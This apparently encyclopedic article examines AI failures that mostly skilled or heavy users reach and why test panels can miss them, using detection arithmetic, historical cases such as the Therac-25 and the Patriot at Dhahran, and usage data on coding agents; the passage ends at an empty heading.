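# AI failures that only skilled users reach, and whether testers resemble those users

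## What it means for only skilled users to reach a failure

An expert-only failure is an AI failure that skilled users trigger at a non-negligible rate and other users almost never trigger. Skilled users may work fast, keep one job going for hours, run several AI systems side by side or change settings that most people leave alone. Testers who do none of this may never create the conditions in which the system breaks, so it can pass its tests and still fail for the people who rely on it most. The problem predates AI. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed patients after practised operators corrected an entry faster than its software could process the change.

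How much the tests miss depends partly on the skill gap, the difference between how skill is distributed among a system's testers and among its users. It also depends on the number of skilled sessions in the tests. If there are too few, testers can miss such a failure nine times out of ten even when there is no skill gap.

### Agents, sessions and tests

Most current AI products run on a language model, a program that reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, for instance to run code or edit files. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before it stops, and a session is a series of turns that share a history. When a long session no longer fits the context window, some products replace its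 earlier part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over a hundred. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

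Figures like these describe part of a usage distribution, which is how often each kind of user, task, session length and setup occurs in real use. Setup includes automatic approval, which lets an agent act without asking the user about each action, and concurrency, the number of agents one user runs at the same time. Software engineers had a version of this idea decades ago. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) described a program's operational profile, meaning its inputs and their relative frequencies.

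An evaluation is a test of a model or of a product that contains one. In the terms that Anthropic's engineers use for agents, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, a grader is the logic that scores the attempt, and a transcript is the complete record. These terms don't specify who writes the messages to the model. The evaluation population is everyone whose interactions with the model count as its tests, including simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the user's part. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) points out that evaluations of agents often treat users as one homogeneous group. A developer can therefore choose tasks carefully and still test with only one sort of person. Anthropic argues that an agent's independence in practice comes from the model, the user and the product together, and that tests before release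 cannot fully characterise it.

### A rate in each group of users

A failure is expert-only when it occurs in a large enough share of skilled users' sessions to matter and in close to none of everyone else's. For example, if a failure occurs in 1 of every 200 skilled sessions and 1 of every million others, and skilled users account for 2% of all sessions, they encounter about 99% of the cases, so it is fair to say that "only" skilled users reach it.

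No particular ratio of failure rates separates failures that only skilled users reach from other failures. If r rises to 1 in 10,000, a skilled session is still fifty times as likely to fail as any other. But the other sessions are so numerous that they account for about half of all failures, and ordinary testing finds the failure about twice as readily as it would if r were zero. "Mostly a problem for skilled users" would then be more accurate than "only skilled users reach it".

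The definition specifies which users meet the failure, but not why they meet it. Skilled users may bring harder tasks, and the difficulty of those tasks could be causing the failure. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) separates the effect of the user from that of the task by keeping the task the same and changing only the user, from an expert persona to a non-expert one. The cause matters to testers because a failure that comes from the length of a session, for example, may also affect unskilled users who keep a session going long enough.

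*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides the most direct data on skill and failure. It used language models to label about 27,000 public ChatGPT transcripts for signs of user skill and signs of failure. Excluding two unusual clusters, 64% of transcripts from the most fluent users contained at least one indicator of failure, against 24% for the least fluent. Skilled users may run into many more failures, but a ratio below three doesn't show that unskilled users "almost never" reach them, and the figure combines failures of every kind. The fluent users also brought harder tasks, with a mean complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale against 1.5, and they objected when an answer was wrong, which made failures easier to see in the transcripts. Some failures within that 64% could be expert-only, but the total doesn't show which.

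### Four kinds of skill

"Skilled" can mean at least four things: fluency with the tool, expertise in the subject, speed, and time spent. *A Survey of Software Learnability* (Grossman, Fitzmaurice and Attar, 2009) divides users of ordinary software in a similar way. It separately rates their experience with computers, with the particular interface and with similar programs, and their knowledge of the domain.

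Tool fluency is skill in operating the AI system. Potts and Sudhof recognise it by habits such as refining a request over several turns and assessing the output critically. They do not measure domain expertise, which is what the user knows about the subject and belongs to a task more than to a person. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python is an expert at a task because they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. In another, a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, another programming language, is a beginner at Rust. Domain expertise changes how people use an agent even where it has nothing to do with coding skill. In sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated expert, each message led to about twelve actions, compared with five in novice sessions.

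In *An Investigation of Metrics for the In Situ Detection of Software Expertise*, Grossman and Fitzmaurice (2015) describe an earlier finding about "skilled novices", who ran individual commands as fast as experts but took twice as long over whole tasks because they chose poor methods. Such users would not help find a failure that takes a clever workflow to reach, but they might do as well as anyone at finding one that depends on the timing of inputs.

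Time spent is the easiest of the four to measure and probably the easiest to overinterpret. Companies usually measure it as tenure, meaning how long, or over how many sessions, a person has used a product. Anthropic's Economic Index report of March 2026 defines high-tenure users as those who signed up at least six months earlier. It warns that early adopters may have differed from the start and that the data leaves out people who gave up. Years of practice also do not guarantee skill. Grossman and Fitzmaurice cite work on computer-aided drafting in which people with formal training and long experience still lacked efficient strategies. They also describe the "isolated expert", who knows only the part of a program that one job requires, and the "naïve expert", who is quick with familiar commands but unaware of others that would help.

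Who counts as a skilled user depends on the failure. If reaching a failure takes both domain expertise and fluency with the tool, a developer who recruits testers only for their professional knowledge may end up with hardly any who can reach it. A group of physicians or tax lawyers, for example, would have the domain expertise but might not include anyone who has ever run four agents at once.

### Rare failures, attacks and unused ability

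Some failures are rare but equally likely for every user. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why tests miss what happens after release. The test queries may differ in kind from those in real use, or there may be too few of them, since test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. Their method addresses the second problem. It estimates the probability that each test query produces a bad output, fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extends that curve to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

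The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. If skilled users are missing from the test set, their sessions are also missing from the curve, and extending the curve will not add them. Failures that only skilled users reach also need a different remedy from failures that anyone can reach. Suppose one failure hits every user once in 10,000 sessions, and another hits skilled users once in 200 sessions and nobody else. If skilled users account for 2% of sessions, the two failures occur equally often overall. More testing of any kind will eventually find the first, with no advantage from using skilled testers, but finding the second depends almost entirely on them.

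Attacks differ from these failures, although attackers are also often skilled and find failures that most people never see. An attacker is looking for a failure and can keep trying until something works, so a single weak point may be enough. Someone closing a company's books at the end of the month wants the system to work and cares about how often a normal session goes wrong. Tests in which people try to break a model's safeguards can be thorough without covering those normal sessions.

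Testers can also underrate a model because they fail to draw out its full ability. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and what they exercise in practice. The company's Economic Index data suggest that users' skill also affects how much of a model's ability they use. High-tenure users were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, and about 3 points more likely when compared within the same narrow task. The newer users left some of the model's ability unused, which is different from not encountering a failure. But a shortage of skilled testers can cause both problems at once, leading a developer to believe the system is less capable and less fragile than it is.

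### The chance that a test finds the failure

The arithmetic is short. Let q be the skilled share of test sessions, p the failure rate in those sessions and n the number of test sessions, and suppose that nobody else ever meets the failure. A session picked at random shows it with probability qp, because the session has to be a skilled one and the failure then has to occur. It stays clean with probability 1 − qp. If the sessions are independent of one another, all n stay clean with probability (1 − qp)^n, and the chance that at least one of them shows the failure is

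1 − (1 − qp)^n

Jones and colleagues use a more general form, in which each query has its own probability of failure and the terms multiply in the same way. Usability researchers have long used the version without q to decide how many people should test a program or website. Nielsen (2000) put the best value for money at around three to five test users. People tend to forget his condition that the formula holds only for comparable users who will use the site in fairly similar ways, and that a site with distinct groups of users needs more testers. The factor q covers the case where one of those groups is small.

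In the example above, skilled users account for 2% of sessions and the failure occurs in 1 in 200 of their sessions, so qp is 1 in 10,000. One developer tests with people who match the user base exactly, and another tests only with skilled users.

| | Sessions that mirror the user base | Skilled sessions only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single session shows the failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
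| Chance that 1,000 sessions find it | about 9.5% | about 99.3% |
| Sessions needed for a 95% chance | 29,956 | 598 |

If the product handles a million sessions a day, the failure occurs in about 100 of them, or 0.01%, which few people would notice on a chart. But the failure is common for skilled users. A skilled user who has five sessions each working day reaches 200 sessions in eight weeks, and has about a 63% chance of meeting the failure at least once in that time.

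The first developer's 1,000 sessions mirror real use, so they estimate the average failure rate without bias. Musa and Ackerman showed that if testers pick cases strictly in proportion to real use, the failure rate they measure should match the rate seen later in the field. But only about 20 of the 1,000 sessions are skilled, and only those can reveal the failure. Even the 29,956 sessions needed for a 95% chance of finding it include only about 600 skilled ones, roughly the number the second developer needs, and more than 29,000 others that could never have shown it. Testers can avoid running those extra sessions by making skilled sessions a stratum, a group they sample separately.

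A clean result is just as easy to misread. After 1,000 mirrored sessions without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than about 3 sessions in 1,000 overall. But only 20 of those sessions came from skilled users, and 20 clean sessions are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a failure in roughly one skilled session out of seven. The pool matched the user base exactly but included too few skilled sessions, the only ones in which the failure could occur.

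Even 99.3% is optimistic, because it treats skilled sessions as interchangeable. In *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, Woolrych and Cockton object that the usability formula rests on unwarranted assumptions about individual differences, and they present evidence that it can fail badly for a realistic test of a website. Individual differences can cause the same problem among skilled users. Suppose only one skilled user in ten has the personal setup that triggers the failure, and for those users it occurs in 1 of every 20 sessions. The average over skilled sessions is still 1 in 200. If ten skilled testers run 100 sessions each, the chance of finding the failure is about 65%, because there is a fair chance that none of them has the setup. If a thousand different skilled users ran one session each, the chance would return to 99.3%.

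Someone also has to notice the failure when it happens. If testers or graders recognise only half of the cases, p is effectively halved, and the mirrored pool's chance of catching it falls from 9.5% to about 4.9%.

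## Older machines that failed under fast, long or unusual use

In three accidents between 1986 and 2001, people doing ordinary work triggered failures that testing had missed. At a cancer clinic in Texas, they worked quickly; at a missile battery in Saudi Arabia, they left the system running for a long time; and at a hospital in Panama, they worked around a limit in the software. None of these systems used AI, but investigators established in unusual detail what the users did and what the makers had expected.

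### Speed: the Therac-25 at Tyler

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine with two modes. For shallow tumours, it used an electron beam, which magnets spread out to make it safe. For deeper ones, it fired an electron current about 100 times as strong at a target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes. *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995) explains that the basic hazard of such machines is a turntable in the wrong position, which leaves no filter to weaken the beam.

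The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the first serious accident there, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). On 21 March 1986, a man came in for his ninth treatment, a 180-rad dose of electrons to his upper back (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, because most treatments used them, then saw that she needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

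The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested. It looked like an underdose, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. According to later simulations, he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

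Her experience also contributed to that second keypress. She testified that malfunctions were common and that most had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators usually pressed one key and carried on.

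The fault lay in how several programs inside the machine shared information while they ran at the same time:

1. When the operator typed "x" and moved to the bottom of the screen, the keyboard program stored the mode in a shared variable two bytes long. It also set another shared variable to mark data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry program read one of the two bytes, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about 8 seconds.
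3. It set the magnets one after another, with a short delay each time. During the first delay it checked whether the operator was editing. It then cleared the flag that triggered the check, so it missed any edit made during the later delays.
4. Within those 8 seconds the operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line. The screen now showed electron mode.
5. A different program used the other byte to move the turntable into the position for electrons. The data-entry program never went back to its own byte, so the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

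The software apparently had no check that the turntable and beam settings agreed. The beam was too intense for the detectors to measure correctly, so they gave a low reading, and the screen showed a massive overdose as an underdose. Programmers call this kind of software fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes finishes first. AI agents working in parallel on the same files can create one too.

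Two AECL engineers spent the day after the accident testing the machine but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The company suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the clinic resumed treating patients on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

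The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After a great deal of effort, they produced the message again and realised that it depended on the speed of the editing. Hager still needed practice before he could produce it at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, Hager told him to make the correction quickly. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

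The engineers' day of tests had almost no chance of finding this failure. In the detection formula, a slow typist's failure rate is about zero, and adding more sessions at the same pace doesn't raise it.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL stated that extensive testing had reduced software errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the number. At a meeting of users, the company's quality assurance manager said that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. That total doesn't measure how often anyone corrected an entry within 8 seconds.

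AECL had also made data entry faster. Early operators complained that typing in a treatment plan took too long, so the company let them copy existing values by pressing return. Leveson says it was unrealistic to assume that operators would check each value carefully before pressing the key.

A test that repeated the correction at many different speeds and measured the dose each time would have caught the fault. The test would not have needed a skilled operator, since a script can type faster than any person, but someone would have had to suspect that speed mattered. AECL may have had a hint, because its quality control manager testified that two clinics had found a "cursor up" problem in 1985. The company believed it had fixed that problem, and nobody has established whether it was related. Leveson, however, argues that the design was so complicated that standard testing methods would most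 likely have missed the known errors, and that the software should have been simple enough to test.

### Beginners and the Therac-20

The fault at Tyler was also present in an older machine, the Therac-20, where beginners set it off. The evidence from Tyler alone makes this look like a clear expert-only failure, because a common mistake became dangerous there when the operator could correct it quickly.

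The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to teach students of radiation therapy. Ever since the centre acquired the machine, it had blown fuses and tripped its circuit breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, tried to reproduce the Therac-25 error and at first could not. Two months later he found that the fuses blew when students edited the settings in certain sequences. New students made many different mistakes and edited the settings in what he called creative ways. He traced the blown fuses to the same software fault that caused the Therac-25 error.

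A developer who had tested the Therac-20 only with experienced operators might have missed a failure that beginners produced several times a week. Skilled people reach some unusual states because they are fast, and beginners reach others because they don't yet know the normal order of steps. The fault was in the code whoever used the machine, but neither group could have fully replaced the other as testers.

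No patient in Chicago was hurt. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on, so the error was just a nuisance. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) uses the comparison to argue that software is safe or unsafe only in the context in which people use it. The older machine's long record without injuries was weak evidence that the new one was safe, because the older machine's hardware had been stopping the errors from doing harm.

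An accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 also supports the case for protective design. A Therac-25 there gave a patient a massive overdose through a different software fault, unrelated to fast editing. According to Leveson and Turner, an AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but the company had not yet installed them. Those changes included a circuit to shut down the beam, independently of the software, after a single abnormally high pulse. Such a circuit can stop an overdose even if nobody has found the fault that causes it.

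AECL's first response had been much narrower. Four days after the second Tyler accident, it sent users a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open, so that operators would have to re-enter a whole prescription to correct a mistake. This prevented fast corrections, but it also removed a convenience that skilled operators relied on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard.

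Protective hardware also has a drawback. In Chicago, it made the fault so harmless that nobody had a pressing reason to explain the blown fuses, which were the best warning available before the deaths in Texas.

### Running time: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the area did not engage the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the battery had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart and that its timing error had grown throughout.

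The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. They expected it to move often to avoid detection, and to operate for only a few hours in each place. But in Saudi Arabia and Israel the army generally kept the batteries in permanent positions, where there was no reason to switch them off.

When a Patriot's radar detects a possible target, the computer predicts where the target will appear next and looks only in that area, which engineers call the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and on the time. The system counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to convert this count to seconds. One tenth has no exact value in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. If a register keeps 23 binary digits after the point and drops the rest, the stored value of one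 tenth is too small by

0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954

An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the calculated time falls behind by about 0.0034 seconds every hour. After 100 hours the count has reached 3.6 million, and the error is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.343 seconds. These results agree with GAO's published figures. The first three columns below are GAO's, and the last takes the 20% shift that Israeli forces had measured after 8 hours and scales it in proportion to running time.

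| Hours without a restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Patriot officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the shift was about five times that limit. GAO's distances in metres imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere it gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still about five times the limit because the limit in metres shrinks by the same proportion.

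Israeli users discovered the problem first. Their commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, while US commanders had decided against recorders, fearing these might cause a shutdown. The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software for the US Army, received the Israeli data on 11 February. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack.

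In the meantime, restarting the system every few hours would have been enough. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. On 21 February, about the day the battery at Dhahran began its continuous run, the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it didn't specify how long was too long. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. They had not used the Israeli data to work out the limit, although the calculation is simple. If 8 hours produce a shift of 20%, then 20 hours produce a shift of 50%.

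Short tests could not have revealed this failure. The range gate would have moved by only about 7 metres in each one-hour test, even if the army had run a thousand of them. A single test of 20 hours or more would have shown the system losing its target. After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to make sure that long operation caused no other difficulties.

A tester could also have found the problem with less effort by starting a simulation with the clock already set to 100 hours, since the error depends on the clock's value. Another option was to measure the error instead of only recording whether the system hit its target. After one hour the calculated time is wrong by a few thousandths of a second, and because the error grows in a straight line, that measurement would have been enough to predict the failure at 20 hours. The Therac-25 had no gradually growing error to measure,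 because a correction either fell within the critical few seconds or did not.

The failure at Dhahran happened because the system ran for longer in the field than its designers had in mind, and it had little to do with the operators' skill. Any crew that left the system on for a day would have run into it. In hour-long test sessions, experienced operators would have been no better than beginners at finding the fault.

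### Workaround: the shielding blocks in Panama

Staff at the Instituto Oncológico Nacional, a cancer hospital in Panama, ran into a failure because they understood their work well enough to find a way around a software limit. In radiotherapy, blocks of shielding material protect healthy tissue from the beam. The hospital's medical physicists traced the outline of each block into a treatment planning system, a program that calculates how the dose will spread and how long the beam must stay on. The program accepted at most four blocks for each beam direction when it produced a full map of the dose.

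Some patients needed a fifth block, for example to protect tissue that surgeons had operated on. *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), by a team of experts that the International Atomic Energy Agency sent to the hospital, describes two successive workarounds. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation but still used all five in the treatment. They knew this would make the dose a few per cent too low but accepted the error as part of a temporary solution.

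In August 2000 they found what seemed to be a better method. They could enter several blocks as one by tracing a loop along the inner edges of all the blocks and then a second loop along the outer edges. The calculated treatment time was essentially right if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about double what it should have been if they ran in the same direction. They used both versions because nobody had written the procedure down. The program gave no warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in their correct positions either way.

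The IAEA team reproduced the error on a simulated beam 15 centimetres square. With both loops in the same direction, the program calculated about half the correct dose at a depth of 10 centimetres. Treatment time is the prescribed dose divided by the rate at which the beam delivers it, so halving the calculated rate doubles the time. The team then tried a single small block in one corner, which should have had almost no effect on the dose at the centre, but the result was just as wrong. The double loop was therefore enough to cause the error, regardless of the number of blocks.

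The hospital treated 28 patients for the wrong length of time before it found the error in March 2001. The FDA put the overexposures at 20 to 100 per cent above the prescribed dose. When the IAEA visited in May, eight of the patients had died, at least five of them probably because of the radiation. eWeek, a technology magazine, later reported that 21 had died within 40 months, though it was unclear how many would have died of cancer anyway.

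The maker's manual stated the limit of four blocks but did not explain how to trace them. Elsewhere it described each block as a separate outline and said the direction of tracing made no difference, which was true for a single outline but not for two loops entered as one block. The manual also told users to verify all results independently. The hospital's physicists checked each other's work, but they assumed the computer's figures were right and checked only that they had copied them correctly into the patients' charts.

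Doctors were the first to notice a problem, in November 2000, when some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea. They asked the physicists to review the treatment plans, but the physicists found nothing wrong because the charts matched the computer's output. More patients developed similar symptoms in December, but the physicists did not find the problem with the treatment times until March 2001. They confirmed it by measuring the dose in a water phantom, a tank of water that stands in for the patient's body.

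The IAEA concluded that the hospital should have tested the new method before using it, either with a phantom or by calculating a treatment time by hand. The error was so large that either test would have clearly revealed it. The maker could also have found the fault by entering outlines that the manual did not describe, but it would have had to think of the double loop. The hospital's staff had a practical reason to try the double loop, and they soon used it even for patients with four blocks or fewer because it was quicker. A method for rare cases thus became routine, and no earlier test of the software could have included that routine.

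In February 2001, while the hospital was still using the new way of entering blocks, outside auditors examined its radiotherapy department. They tested the planning system with an open beam, with a beam passing through a wedge-shaped filter and with one shielding block, and measured doses within 2.1% of those prescribed. They did not test the new method, which was injuring patients. Nobody had told them about it, and no written procedures described it.

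In an earlier audit, in 1999, the auditors had picked patients' charts at random and recalculated the treatment times by hand, a check that might have caught this error. The hospital treated about 500 patients during the period of the accident, so roughly 1 chart in 18 contained the error. Ten charts picked at random from that period would have had a little over a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditors would have needed about 50 for a 95% chance. If they had asked the physicists which cases required something the software did not normally allow, they could have checked those charts directly, and one chart with both loops in the same direction would have been enough to reveal the error.

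## How skill and heavy use are distributed among AI users

Few people use AI heavily, but those who do account for a large share of the work that AI systems carry out. In June 2026, fewer than 1 in 100 of OpenAI's active individual users had recently used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, yet Codex produced about a sixth of the output generated for all active individual users. In the detection formula, q is the skilled share of test sessions. A developer who wants q to match real use therefore has to decide whether to count people, sessions or the amount of work.

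Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own products and benefit if customers believe that practice improves results. The logs are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. To protect users' privacy, the companies used language models to rate qualities such as expertise, success and task difficulty from the transcripts. Counts of turns, minutes and tokens are the most reliable evidence because they don't depend on those ratings.

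### Long turns and looser supervision

For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects two causes for the decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

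Turns in this top 0.1% are therefore at least 60 times as long as the median turn. A tester would have to pick 2,995 real turns at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one that long.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University checked these numbers independently in *SWE-chat*, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, nine turns in ten took less than a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters working on public code, so they aren't typical users either. But although the two samples are quite different, in both of them most turns are very short and a few last most of an hour.

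A long turn doesn't prove that the user is skilled. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model shortens turns and a more ambitious task lengthens them. A stuck agent also produces a long turn. About 17% of users' interruptions of Claude Code were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Automatic approval has a clearer link to experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

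Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people eventually changing that setting. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more correction. The study, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such people were probably unusual from the start, so the curve may reflect differences between heavy and light users as much as changes in individual users over time.

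Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision. In SWE-chat, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the result, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. A skilled user who never interrupts may still check everything the agent produces.

How much people take part in an agent's work depends on the task as well as the user. On Anthropic's API, which developers use to build on its models, a person took part in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic can't see how experienced those users are. It suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, which would apply to a beginner with a big job as much as to an expert.

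### Counting people or counting output

The best data on how unevenly people use agents comes from Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Most of them work at OpenAI, and two academics took part as paid contractors. The paper compares people on personal plans, people whose employers pay for business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. The table gives its figures for the period up to 11 June 2026. A "skill" in Codex is a saved set of instructions for a recurring job, which users can share.

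| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex in the last 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during one week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a skill during one week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

In the first column, under 1% of people used Codex, but they generated 16.5% of the output tokens with it. The average Codex user in that group therefore generated more than 16 times as many tokens with Codex as the average active user did with both products together. In organisations, where agents are more common, the ratio is about 3.7.

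The average engineer in client organisations produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers generated. The figures differ because the first gives every engineer equal weight, including the many who never open Codex, while the second gives every token equal weight. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. A developer who recruited engineers at random would get a panel whose average member used Codex for about a quarter of their tokens, even though Codex produces most of the tokens that engineers generate.

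The right unit to count depends on how a failure arises. If an agent can go wrong at any step, failures will be roughly proportional to the amount of work, and a few heavy users will meet most of them. If a failure happens once, when someone installs the product, the number of failures will depend on the number of people. For a fault that appears only after half an hour of continuous work, the sensible unit is the long turn, and even a large random sample of users may include very few of those.

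Token counts measure how much work the system did, so judging a user's skill requires other evidence. An agent writes a great deal even for a simple request, because it reads files, runs commands and reports on them. Someone who leaves an agent repeating the same steps all afternoon without progress will look like a heavy user in the token count.

### Parallel agents and running time

Johnston and colleagues measured the most Codex agents each person had running at once during one week, counting turns in separate threads as concurrent if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About a third of users outside OpenAI ran at least two agents at once, and most of those never ran more than two. Inside OpenAI, only about one person in nine never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once.

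Running agents in parallel is therefore very rare among individual users. If under 1% of them have Codex and 36% of those run agents in parallel, fewer than 4 in every 1,000 do so. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different periods, but a random sample of 1,000 individual users would still include a handful of such people at most, and hardly anyone running five agents.

Running time is even more uneven. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours in an average day, or roughly three agents running around the clock. That total had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April. It somewhat overstates the work done because it includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses. Outside OpenAI, totals were much lower, though the 99th percentile had grown since April by about 50% among individuals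 and 25% in organisations.

OpenAI's staff are unusual in that they have no limits on how much they use the models, they receive training, and many of their tasks are close to the systems they build. Johnston and colleagues present this use as a view of what heavy use may become, and say it isn't typical today. The difference between staff and typical users also matters wherever a company's staff serve as its testers.

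OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) also compares staff with customers, using the number of tokens ChatGPT spends reasoning before it answers. Among Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many of these tokens as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as that median user. A few extreme users can raise an average, so the figure for employees may overstate the typical employee's use. On the other hand, it leaves out Codex, the main tool of OpenAI's engineers and researchers. The document promotes OpenAI's partnerships with governments, and a large gap between typical and possible use helps its case.

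It also reports that 19% of monthly ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. Their employers give them access to these features, which a product team probably regards as basic. A test panel made up entirely of enthusiasts would misrepresent these light users.

Use also varies between companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user, then compares the top tenth with a band around the middle. In January 2026 the top firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the typical ones, and by June the ratio was 8.3. Some gap is inevitable because the firms are grouped by use, and the firms in the top tenth may change from month to month. But the ranking method can't explain why the ratio tripled in five months. The ratio reached 11.7 in information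 and technology and 5.3 in manufacturing.

Only 19% of weekly users in the top firms worked with skills, compared with 3% in typical firms. A heavy-use company still has many people who do nothing advanced with the product. Recruiting testers from such a company would raise the share of heavy users on a panel, but wouldn't guarantee that any particular tester is a heavy user.

### Expertise and success

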